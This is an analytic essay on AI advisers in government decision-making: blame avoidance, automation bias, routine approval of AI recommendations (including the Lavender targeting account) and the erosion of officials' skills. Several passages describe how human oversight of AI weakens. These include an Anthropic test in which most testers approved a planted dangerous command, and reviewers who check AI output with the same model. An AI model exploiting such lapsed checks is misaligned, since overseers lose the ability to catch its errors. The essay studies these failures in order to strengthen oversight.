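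### Could AI slow decisions down?

AI might instead slow crisis decisions. In a Carnegie Endowment article, *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe a workshop in which experts on technology and the region worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and the reasons for its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the human experts in the room.

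Chivvis and Kavanagh give two other reasons to expect delay. The first is that AI produces more material, which somebody has to weigh and authenticate. In the exercise, a fake video appeared to show Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, and officials would have to establish whether such a video was real while the public demanded action. The second is that AI makes an opponent's intentions harder to judge. The experts struggled to tell whether a Chinese move came from a person or a machine, and so whether it was deliberate.

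Such doubts can make a crisis not only slower but more dangerous. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate when an opponent's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. A leader might therefore respond more harshly to a software fault than to a human mistake.

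A slower process doesn't always give leaders more time to decide. If ministers must act by midnight and their staff spend two hours checking the AI's work, ministers have two hours less to argue. If there is no fixed deadline, the same checking delays the decision and may improve it, although Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that delay can also give the opponent the initiative. A blockade can last for weeks, so it leaves leaders more time to ask questions than most crises do. A government could also adopt a rule requiring a pause before it acts, but the rule wouldn't delay an opponent's attack.

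The workshop's experts were also dealing with an unfamiliar, imaginary adviser, so they had good reason to question it. Chivvis and Kavanagh recognise that people may behave differently if they are very confident in the system. One expert compared having AI at the table to having Henry Kissinger there, and Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that officials short of time could feel strong pressure to go along with the AI.

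They recommend training and practice so that officials learn where a system works well and where it fails. This should help, but familiarity also removes some of the caution that slowed the experts down.

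## Fear of blame

A leader with plenty of time may still follow advice she thinks is wrong, because she would be in more trouble for rejecting advice that turned out to be right than for following advice that turned out to be wrong. From the outside this looks like automation bias, which is trusting an automated adviser too much, but a leader who fears blame may not trust the adviser at all.

### Why officials avoid blame

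In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. If a tax reform leaves a million households £50 better off and another million £50 worse off, the losers are more likely to remember it at the next election.

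Politicians therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda, look for scapegoats, leave hard decisions to others and adopt popular positions. Weaver adds that they give up discretion even when they could have won credit by using it. Experiments by Munis and Ashton support his premise about voters, who were quicker to punish politicians for bad behaviour than to reward them for good behaviour. In most cases the effect was stronger when the politician belonged to the other party.

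Officials who never face an election avoid blame too, as Christopher Hood shows in *The Blame Game* (2011). Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, point out that Hood's list of ways to avoid blame includes formulae, algorithms and computer programs. These reduce officials' discretion, and officials can't be accused of choosing badly if they had no choice. An AI strategic adviser protects a minister less than a binding formula does, because she still has to decide, but she can at least say that she took the best advice available.

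Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish blame avoidance before anything has gone wrong from blame avoidance afterwards. Following an adviser to protect oneself from later blame is the first kind. It is harder to spot because a minister who quietly drops her objection to a recommendation leaves no trace of it, whereas blaming staff after a disaster happens in public.

### What a recorded recommendation changes

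*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) quotes a scenario from the legal scholar Harry Surden in which a judge releases a defendant despite a high automated risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, critics can point to a precise-looking number that the judge overrode. In Surden's account, the judge would have been safer following the recommendation and citing the score.

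*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a similar case in Milwaukee. The district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Critics objected, among other things, that the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment.

Human advisers also leave records, but they usually disagree on big decisions, so a leader can later name a respected official who supported the option she picked. If the cabinet has one official AI adviser that makes one recommendation on each item, a minister who prefers another option must explain why she thought she knew better than the adviser.

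The record matters less if nobody outside the room will see it. Recommendations about war would normally be secret, but they can leak, and a later inquiry could ask for them.

### A model of the choice

Suppose a health minister has to choose between two vaccine suppliers. The AI adviser recommends the first, but she thinks that only the second will deliver on time. The wrong choice would cause the same delay either way. She gets no blame if her choice works, 2 units if she follows the adviser and is wrong, and 10 units if she overrides it and is wrong. If p is the chance that she is right and the adviser is wrong:

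expected blame for following = 2 × p

expected blame for overriding = 10 × (1 − p)

Overriding brings less blame only if p is above 10/12, or about 83%. If the two mistakes brought equal blame, the threshold would be 50%, and she would pick the supplier she thought more likely to deliver.

Suppose a leader who wants to minimize blame gets 10 units of it for each mistake she makes by overriding an AI adviser, and 2 for each mistake she makes by following it. When she is between 50% and 83% sure that the advice is wrong, she follows it anyway. Say she faces 100 such decisions and has a 70% chance of being right in each. If she always overrides the adviser, she makes 30 mistakes and gets 300 units of blame. If she always follows it, she makes 70 mistakes but gets only 140 units.

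Fear of blame is harmful when a leader has a good reason to disagree with the AI adviser, but not when she should follow its advice anyway.

A minister who cares only about blame would be unusually bad. If she also considers the delay as bad as 10 units of blame, regardless of whose idea the choice was, her threshold falls from 83% to 62.5%.

The threshold also falls if following bad advice is itself costly:

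| Blame for following bad advice | Blame for a wrong override | She overrides if she is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 83% sure |
| 5 | 10 | 67% sure |
| 8 | 10 | 56% sure |
| 10 | 10 | 50% sure |
| 15 | 10 | 40% sure |

In the last row, the public is so hostile to ministers who use a machine as an excuse that she overrides the adviser even when she thinks it is probably right. If she cares only about blame, her threshold depends only on the ratio of the two penalties, so a harsher press that doubled both would not change it.

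The model assumes that people find out about every mistake, but some go unnoticed. If a leader cancels a parade because of a bomb threat and no bomb goes off, nobody can prove that the parade would have been safe, so she runs little risk of blame whatever the adviser recommended. If it recommended cancelling, she would override it only if she were nearly certain that the parade would be safe. If it recommended going ahead, she could cancel anyway. Fear of blame can therefore lead her to follow the adviser or to override it, depending on which mistake people would notice.

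The numbers 2 and 10 are invented. Writers on the subject often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence: that the public blames people less for following AI, that officials believe it does, and that this belief changes their decisions. Officials could be wrong about the public and still act on their belief, or be right and still decide on the merits.

### Whom the public blames

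Ozer and colleagues tested the first claim in two experiments, registering their predictions in advance. In the first, 2,765 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decided alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison.

The researchers expected people to blame the judge less for following the algorithm and more for overriding it. Instead, compared with a judge who decided alone, people blamed the judge about 9 points more on a 100-point scale for following the algorithm and about 6 points more for overriding it. The difference between following and overriding was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no effect on people's willingness to vote for the judge. The results did not differ significantly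 when the advice came from the probation officer instead of the algorithm.

People put some blame on the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. In the second experiment, with 1,423 people, none of the differences in blame was significant. If the public treats ministers the same way, the two penalties in the model are about equal and the threshold is close to 50%.

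Some participants seem to have felt that a judge who followed the algorithm had failed to use their own judgment, although Ozer and colleagues warn that the evidence for this explanation is not very robust. Participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than those who trusted them least when the judge overrode the algorithm, and about 17% less when the judge followed it. This matters because an official may worry less about the average voter than about auditors, senior colleagues and the members of an inquiry, who probably trust experts more than most people do.

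A Chinese survey experiment gave a different result. Tao, Wan and Wen (2024), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, asked 1,098 citizens about errors by government authorities. The citizens blamed the authorities less when AI had made or assisted with the decision than when people had made it alone. This supports the idea that AI shields authorities from blame, but the experiment did not test whether they are blamed less for following AI than for overriding it.

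The two results may differ because of the country and because of who made the mistake. People expect a judge to decide personally, but may expect that less of an office that handles routine cases. A head of government deciding whether to impose a blockade is more like the judge.

The strongest evidence that people punish overrides comes from mock-jury studies of doctors. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, participants judged a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and 50% did when an AI system had also missed the bleed. When the AI had found the bleed, about 73% sided with the patient. Telling participants how often the system raised false alarms lowered that share.

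An earlier experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, with 2,000 American adults, suggests that doctors can reduce their risk of liability by accepting an AI system's advice when it recommends standard treatment. When the system recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting it in favour of standard treatment gave no similar protection.

Jurors can compare a radiologist's decision with normal practice, and experts can look at the scan again, but there is no standard way to handle a hostage crisis. A leader who ignored a specific factual warning would be closer to the radiologist's position. If her AI adviser had reported that a dam was about to fail, and it failed, she would find it very hard to defend having done nothing.

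### What officials expect

There is much less evidence about what officials believe. Hartmann and Wenzelburger interviewed six people involved in criminal justice in Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, where courts use a risk assessment program called COMPAS. The interviewees said the scores gave them more information and made difficult decisions less like guesswork. The researchers had expected to hear about blame instead, since a judge who releases a dangerous person can face a public outcry.

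The researchers did not ask about blame directly, because the subject is sensitive, and they accept that people may have preferred not to mention it. One interviewee did say that judges now ask whether anyone has done a COMPAS assessment, and that a lawyer who says no had "better have a reason". This is pressure to consult the program rather than to obey it, but the two could be hard to separate once everyone has seen the score.

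Other accounts mention blame more openly. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She also quotes a school therapist who found it hard to imagine letting a person go after software had rated them high risk. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that at least some professionals think about how an override would look. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how judges use risk scores to manage their legitimacy, which depends on bureaucratic and political expectations as well as the law.

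Officials who misjudge how harshly the public would punish a failed override may not find out. They can learn their mistake only by overriding the adviser and failing, and an official who fears the punishment will rarely override.

### Bail decisions in Kentucky

The best evidence that a recommendation changes real decisions comes from Albright's study of bail in Kentucky. Court officers scored each defendant's risk by adding up points for things like a pending case or an earlier failure to appear in court. A score of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. An officer then phoned a judge, who took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to put up money to leave jail before trial.

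In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

This allowed Albright to separate the effect of blame from the effect of information. The law did not change how officers calculated the risk, and they could already tell judges whether it was low, moderate or high. If recommendations matter only because they give judges information about the defendant, this one should not have changed judges' decisions. If they also protect judges from blame when a released defendant commits a crime, lenient decisions should have become more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones.

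Her data cover about 131,000 cases. Lenient decisions in low-risk and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, from a starting level of 31%, an increase of about half. The increase was about 40% for cases close to the line between moderate and high risk.

These figures may partly reflect better information, because the law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional. To estimate how often judges already used it, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Before the law, crossing that line had about 80% of the effect it had afterwards, which suggests that judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% reduces the effect of the recommendation in marginal cases to between 30% and 40%.

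She also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so judges learned nothing new from the recommendation. The share of lenient decisions in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

This is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information, but weaker evidence that fear of blame is the reason. Albright did not measure judges' fears, and says only that the results are consistent with lower liability. Judges may also have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or have found it easier not to give a reason. Because an elected legislature set the recommendation, judges could also share the blame with politicians, not just with a scoring system.

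Judges were also far from deferring wholesale. Even after the law, they required money or kept the defendant in jail in roughly half the cases where it recommended leniency. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people were in jail, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. Jail numbers may have changed little partly because defendants who can afford money bail go free anyway.

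### Managers who want someone to blame

Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested the effect of blame more directly in *Managerial advice-taking*. They asked 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to forecast sales of walking frames. Each received the same poor forecast, supposedly from either a marketing expert or an AI system, and could adjust it. Managers whose final forecast was off by more than 10% had to write a justification for the board, but some had been told they would not have to if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged.

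| Adviser | Average adjustment with no excuse | Average adjustment with an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI system | 5.18% | 5.99% |

Managers with a human adviser made smaller changes when they had an excuse, which made their forecasts slightly worse. Managers with an AI adviser had the same excuse but did not use it. The researchers think managers doubted that a superior would let them blame a machine.

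The groups with an excuse had only 23 and 33 people, and the difference between human and AI advisers narrowly missed statistical significance. Managers who felt at ease interacting with the AI adviser changed its forecast less than those who did not. A modern chatbot that can explain and defend its advice may therefore be easier to blame than the forecasting system in this experiment.

People don't always hand unpleasant decisions to a machine when they can. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, gave 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany the chance to let an algorithm decide whom to promote or dismiss. Participants were somewhat more inclined to delegate dismissals than promotions, but this depended on whether they had tested the algorithm first and how much they trusted it. Overall, their aversion to algorithms outweighed their wish to avoid blame.

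How hard it is to disagree may depend on small details of procedure. Aschauer and colleagues cite earlier research in which forecasters made fewer and smaller changes when they had to explain them in writing. A government that wants a record of every override could therefore discourage overrides by accident, particularly if ministers can accept a recommendation without giving a reason.

### Leaders who answer to voters

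An elected leader gains less protection from blame by following an adviser than her staff do. She has no superior to excuse her, and her opponents can blame her for trusting the adviser as well as for the decision. Miller and Reeves, in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found that executives do better in a crisis if they accept responsibility than if they try to deflect blame, because people think better of them as leaders. If so, saying that the AI recommended a decision would be a poor defence.

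But a leader may not know or believe this. The politicians Weaver describes pass the buck because they expect it to work, and a leader close to an election may be especially nervous.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who committed crimes or missed court changed little.

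This fits the idea that judges wanted the algorithm to shield them from blame, but they may instead have wanted to look tough on crime. Both motives would lead them to detain high-risk defendants. To tell the motives apart, researchers would need to know whether judges also became more likely to follow recommendations to release people. If looking tough was the main motive, a leader in an election year would accept advice that voters liked and reject advice that they didn't. That would be closer to selective adherence than to wholesale deference.

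Fear of blame probably has more influence on ministers and officials, because they do have superiors. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* describes research by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen, who gave elected officials data on how well public services were performing. The data made them more willing to hold public servants responsible, but only when performance was poor. An official who overrides an AI adviser can therefore expect blame if the decision fails, but may get little credit if it succeeds.

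Suppose an official in the foreign ministry thinks the AI adviser is wrong to recommend sanctions, but isn't sure enough to risk her career over it. She leaves her doubts out of the ministry's paper, and her counterparts in the finance ministry and the intelligence services do the same. The leader sees all three institutions agree with the adviser and approves the sanctions. Even if the leader isn't afraid of blame herself, she never hears the objections that might have changed her mind.

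## How consultation turns into routine approval

Fear of blame keeps officials quiet about doubts they already have. Officials who rely on an AI adviser may also have fewer doubts, because they no longer do the work that used to raise them. An office can gradually come to approve whatever the adviser recommends without anyone deciding that it should.

### Five steps in a leader's office

Suppose a neighbouring country starts filling a new dam, and less water reaches the farms downstream. The prime minister's staff have to advise her on how to respond.

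At first, officials use the AI adviser only to check facts. A junior official asks how much water a treaty with a neighbouring country guarantees, and the adviser gives her the right figure in seconds, so she doesn't phone the water ministry's lawyer as she would have a year earlier. The lawyer might also have mentioned that the neighbour's government faces an election in May and won't back down before then.

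Next the adviser summarises papers. Four ministries have sent 60 pages, and at eleven at night the office welcomes a two-page version. But then nobody in the office reads the agriculture ministry's warning on page 41 that the reservoirs will probably run dry in August. A summary can also leave out the word "probably". The Atlantic Council's *AI agents promise a life free from friction* (2026) warns that fluent answers with no mention of uncertainty can make users feel falsely certain.

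The AI adviser then begins to draft the options. It can produce five in a minute, perhaps including one that the staff would have missed, but officials stop arguing about what the problem is. If a neighbouring country is filling a dam and the request describes this as a treaty dispute, the adviser may suggest a protest, arbitration or sanctions, but not paying the neighbour to fill the dam more slowly.

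In the fourth step, the adviser recommends arbitration. Staff find it easier to edit a recommendation than to write one, but they no longer start by ranking the options themselves.

Finally, the recommendation becomes the default. The office tells the ministries that arbitration will go ahead unless one of them objects by Thursday. Diplomats use a similar "silence procedure" for texts they expect nobody to oppose, and it clears routine business quickly. But nobody has to make the case for arbitration any more. An opponent has until Thursday to build a case against it, and will probably get more blame for being wrong than someone who stayed silent.

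There is no public record of a leader's office going through all five steps. An office could stop after the second, or start near the end. The UAE Cabinet's adviser, for example, offered final recommendations from its launch.

An observer with access to the office could look for different signs at each step:

| What the adviser does | What to measure | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Checks facts | Calls from the office to specialists | Fewer calls, even on unfamiliar subjects |
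| Summarises papers | Share of original papers that someone opens | Nobody opens the originals, even for major decisions |
| Drafts options | Number of options written without AI | The number falls to zero |
| Names a preferred option | Share of recommendations that staff change | Changes become rare on hard and easy questions alike |
| Supplies the default | Time per review, and number of objections | Major decisions get no more time than minor ones |

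These figures mean little without a baseline. The Foreign Service Journal (2026), a magazine for American diplomats, suggests recording how people do a task before they adopt an AI tool, then checking what has changed after three to six months.

If staff used to change 20% of recommendations and now change 4%, they may have stopped reading carefully, or the adviser may have improved. A better test is to plant a bad recommendation and see whether staff catch it.

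Anthropic ran a test like this on people using Claude Code, its programming tool, which asked for permission before running commands. Users approved 97% of the requests, but this proves little because most commands were safe. So the company recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

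Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, and the testers were not risking their own projects. Ordinary users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so people seem to examine a plan more carefully than a single command. A prime minister reading about the dam is more like someone reviewing a plan, while her staff, with dozens of minor papers to clear, are more like someone approving commands.

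### Why people check less

In research on automation, complacency means checking a system less than one should. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A leader's office is in this situation most days. An official with 30 papers to clear by evening will concentrate on the kinds that have caused trouble before, which seldom include those from a reliable adviser.

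Each correct recommendation also makes the next check seem less worthwhile. If the adviser makes a serious mistake in one paper out of 200, an official who spends half an hour checking each paper will spend 100 hours, on average, for every serious mistake. She will probably stop checking properly long before then, so she will be paying less attention when a mistake does appear. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes a similar problem in cancer screening and airport security, where people are more likely to miss a target when targets are very rare.

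Experience may not help much. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, though the West Point cadets' results give some reason to doubt this. Their review also predates chatbots, which, unlike autopilots, can answer questions about their advice.

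In another Anthropic study, described by The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. The experienced users may have become complacent, or they may have learned which tasks it did well.

Checking an adviser's work less can be sensible when the adviser improves. Suppose an adviser is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and staff catch half of its mistakes, so 5 get through. A better adviser is wrong in only 4, and even if staff catch just one of those, 3 get through. The government would be worse off with the better adviser and less checking only if those 3 mistakes did more damage than the 5, which is possible if the better adviser fails mainly in unusual crises.

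Sometimes people should not intervene at all. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The computer sets the aircraft's angle, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely. Kahn uses the example to argue that putting a person in front of a machine can give a false sense of security. But the Navy can learn from thousands of similar launches how far to trust the computer, whereas there is no such record for a dispute over a dam.

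### Why four reviewers may be no better than one

A government may feel safe because a recommendation passes through many hands. Suppose a desk officer, a head of unit, a private secretary and a chief of staff each review it, and each catches a bad recommendation half the time. If they work independently, the chance that all four miss it is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%

Now suppose all four review the recommendation by asking the same AI model whether it is sound. If the model has a blind spot for the mistake, all four miss it. Otherwise, the desk officer catches it and the other three add nothing. If the model misses half of all bad recommendations, half of them pass despite the four signatures. Ten more reviewers who asked the same model would leave the figure at 50%, but one equally good reviewer who worked without it would cut the figure to 25%.

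Human reviewers are seldom fully independent, even without AI. Cymek had people search images for rare targets, either alone or as one of two inspectors. The second inspector spent significantly less time searching when the first inspector's marks were visible, but showed no sign of reduced effort when they were hidden. In both cases, teams still found more targets than people working alone, so a second reviewer was useful even when less careful.

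Other research that Cymek cites is less reassuring. In one study, people spent less time checking a document and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable colleague, but not when they followed a less reliable one. In another, which used a simulated chemical plant, pairs together checked no more of the automated decisions than one person did alone.

The order in which people give opinions also matters. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites research showing that when people decide one after another, early opinions can lock the group into a wrong choice. If the AI drafts the first paper, its opinion comes earliest and could have this effect.

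Giving reviewers different models should help, but perhaps less than a government would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors among AI systems from different suppliers when they graded work, including among the suppliers' more advanced models.

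*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material caught 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model caught 56.7%, which still left more than two errors in five undetected. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

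### Lavender

The best-known account of approval becoming routine comes from the war in Gaza. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) spoke to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described an AI system called Lavender that had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to these sources, the army checked a sample of the system's results early in the war, found them about 90% accurate, and gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or finding out why the system had chosen someone. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

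At that speed, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 10% of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. Checking a target's sex might catch a woman among them, but not a man the system had wrongly marked as a militant.

The Israeli military denied having a kill list. According to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and that its tools help analysts gather intelligence. The Conversation quotes its statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts partly agree, since in both a machine looks at the data first, and that what matters is how people then vet the results. The military's statement describes what analysts have to do,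 but some of them could still have spent 20 seconds doing it. The 20-second figure is one person's description of their own practice, and nobody has published review times for the whole army.

The officers who reviewed Lavender's targets had a very different job from a leader's advisers. They approved one similar target after another, under pressure to keep up, whereas a decision about a dam is one of a kind, passes through several offices, and can often wait another week. And if Abraham's sources are right, commanders had authorised the quick reviews, so the officers were following a policy rather than gradually becoming careless.

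A government could test its AI adviser on several hundred past decisions, find that it was right on 90% of them, and conclude that staff no longer need to examine each new recommendation. The test would show roughly how many mistakes to expect, but not which recommendations contain them.

### The willingness to say no

Military planning is closer to a leader's work than choosing individual targets is. Christopher Denzel, a US Marine Corps planner at the headquarters of American forces in Japan, has used language models to help plan the command's long-term work. Denzel (2026) argues in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* that the main thing headquarters now lack is "the willingness to say no", rather than time.

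Before AI, staff had to work hard to produce a coherent plan, and this forced them to dwell on the difficult questions. A model can now write one almost instantly that gives every objective some weight, which hides the fact that nobody has decided which comes first. In the dam dispute, it might write a plan to protect farmers, stay friendly with the neighbour and keep costs down. The plan would read well, but the prime minister wouldn't learn from it which of these to give up if she can't have them all.

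Denzel has seen staffs accept coherent AI recommendations as a substitute for a decision. He thinks the usual reminder that nobody can automate judgment may even make this easier, because staff can repeat it and carry on as before. Polished drafts are probably harder to refuse as well. A chief of staff can send back a muddled draft without knowing much about dams, but to reject a clear, well-organised one she has to find something wrong with its substance.

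Denzel's own team found a better use for the models, asking them to describe the command's roles. Several of the descriptions were neat and defensible, but each failed in a different place, usually by putting one role above another. New descriptions took almost no effort to produce, so the planners could compare where they failed. They concluded that the command had three roles that did not fit into a single scheme, and advised the commander to accept this. Denzel wants staffs to present AI-written framings with an analysis of where each one fails, so that the commander can see what he has to decide.

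This is one planner's experience, and he does not count how often staffs used AI well or badly. But it shows that the third step, in which AI drafts the options, can lead to more human judgment if staff use the drafts to find disagreements.

### Leaders who ignore their advisers

Heads of government seem unlikely to defer to an AI adviser. Many reached the top by trusting their own judgment when others told them they would fail, and they ignore economists, generals and their own parties when it suits them. Their ministers often belong to rival factions. A finance minister who would lose money under a recommendation has a strong reason to look for its flaws, however reliable the adviser has been.

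This is a good objection to the idea that a leader will approve everything, but it is weaker against deference by her staff. Suppose her office handles 1,000 papers a year and she takes a personal interest in 50. However proud she is, her staff may approve the other 950 as the adviser recommends. Staff can also bring in AI without the leader's involvement. Downing Street said in November 2026 that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech before Prime Minister Andy Burnham addressed his party in Wales (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, 2026). It added that the suggestions were not used, so this was consultation and not deference.

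Even on the 50 papers she cares about, a proud leader may depend on the adviser more than she realises. If she rejects arbitration over the dam because it looks weak and imposes sanctions instead, she is still choosing from the adviser's list and relying on its estimate of what sanctions would cost. Her reason for rejecting the advice is also unrelated to whether it was right, so she may be no better at catching bad recommendations than a leader who accepts them all.

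Rivalry between ministers is probably a better protection than pride, as long as each ministry has its own experts look for flaws instead of using the same AI model.

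## The ironies of automation and the loss of individual skill

Experts can find the flaws in an AI adviser's recommendation only if they still know how to do the work themselves. After years of leaving it to the adviser, they may have forgotten how, and their younger colleagues may never have learned. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on the people who supervise it, even though automation makes their job harder to do well.

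### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's typical worker is an operator in a plant's control room. A computer keeps the process on target, and the operator watches it and takes over if something goes wrong.

Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. Automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by removing the easy parts. An AI adviser might estimate what sanctions would cost and leave a leader to judge whether an ally would feel betrayed by them. But she may have learned much of what she knows about the ally by arguing over costs with its finance minister.

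The operator also has to supervise a machine that does the job better than he can. If the computer considers more factors than a person could, and does so faster, he can't check its reasoning as it works. He can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. A minister has much the same problem with a recommendation that draws on 400 documents. Bainbridge argues that if people must check the details, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. A finance ministry might therefore choose an adviser with a simpler economic model that its officials understand, and accept slightly worse forecasts.

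Taking over is harder still because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator moves the process to a new setting with few adjustments. An operator who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and he can't easily tell whether the process is faulty or he has misjudged it. He also needs more skill than usual, because he takes over only when something is already wrong. Similarly, a foreign minister who has relied on her AI adviser for two years might reject its plan in the middle of a crisis. If the rival reacts badly to her first message, she may not know whether she misread the rival or worded the message badly.

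In 2009, ice caused the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 to disagree, and the autopilot shut off over the Atlantic. The pilots then put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, blame both human error and the confusing number of alerts. They also describe a concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills by leaving them few difficult situations to handle. Even so, automation has made flying much safer overall.

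An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A leader who has read only summaries for months lacks the equivalent knowledge, such as which general has been promising too much lately.

Bainbridge thought that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out what to do themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. She also wondered whether operators would learn less from a very clear display, because people remember information better when they have to work out what it means. If she was right, a leader may remember less from an excellent one-page briefing than from a mediocre ten-page one.

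Operators of the first automated plants had learned the job by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Classroom teaching of the theory is a poor substitute for practice, since this kind of knowledge develops through use and feedback. Today's senior officials also learned their jobs without AI advisers, so a government could use one for 20 years before it discovered what their successors can't do.

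Her final irony is that the most successful systems may need the most investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Where leaders differ from plant operators

Plant operators know what temperature they want, soon see whether they have reached it, and make similar adjustments repeatedly. A leader deciding whether to recognise a breakaway state may disagree with her cabinet about what a good result would be, wait ten years for the result, and never face the same choice again.

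A leader may have less skill to lose than an operator, since feedback on her decisions is so slow that she learns little from practice, as Tetlock's forecasting study suggests. But it would also be harder to notice if she got worse, because her decline might show only as one bad decision that looks like bad luck, whereas the temperature swings when an operator gets worse.

Leaders also keep practising some of their skills. However much a prime minister relies on her adviser for strategy, she still has to persuade her party and answer questions in parliament. She also usually has hours or days to take over, whereas an operator may have minutes. Bainbridge was impressed by how well people solve problems when they are not under time pressure.

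### The problem of rarity

A good adviser would seldom need overriding on the biggest questions. Suppose crises that call for an override come at random, once in ten years on average. The chance that a leader who serves for *t* years never meets one is:

P(none) = e^(−t/10)

For five years this is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The same assumption gives the chance of meeting one or more:

| Years in the job | No such crisis | Exactly one | Two or more |
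|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 10 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 30 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Most leaders who serve five years would never face a crisis in which they needed to override the adviser, and only 9% would face a second one where they could use what they learned from the first. An official who spent 30 years in the same line of work would probably see at least two such crises.

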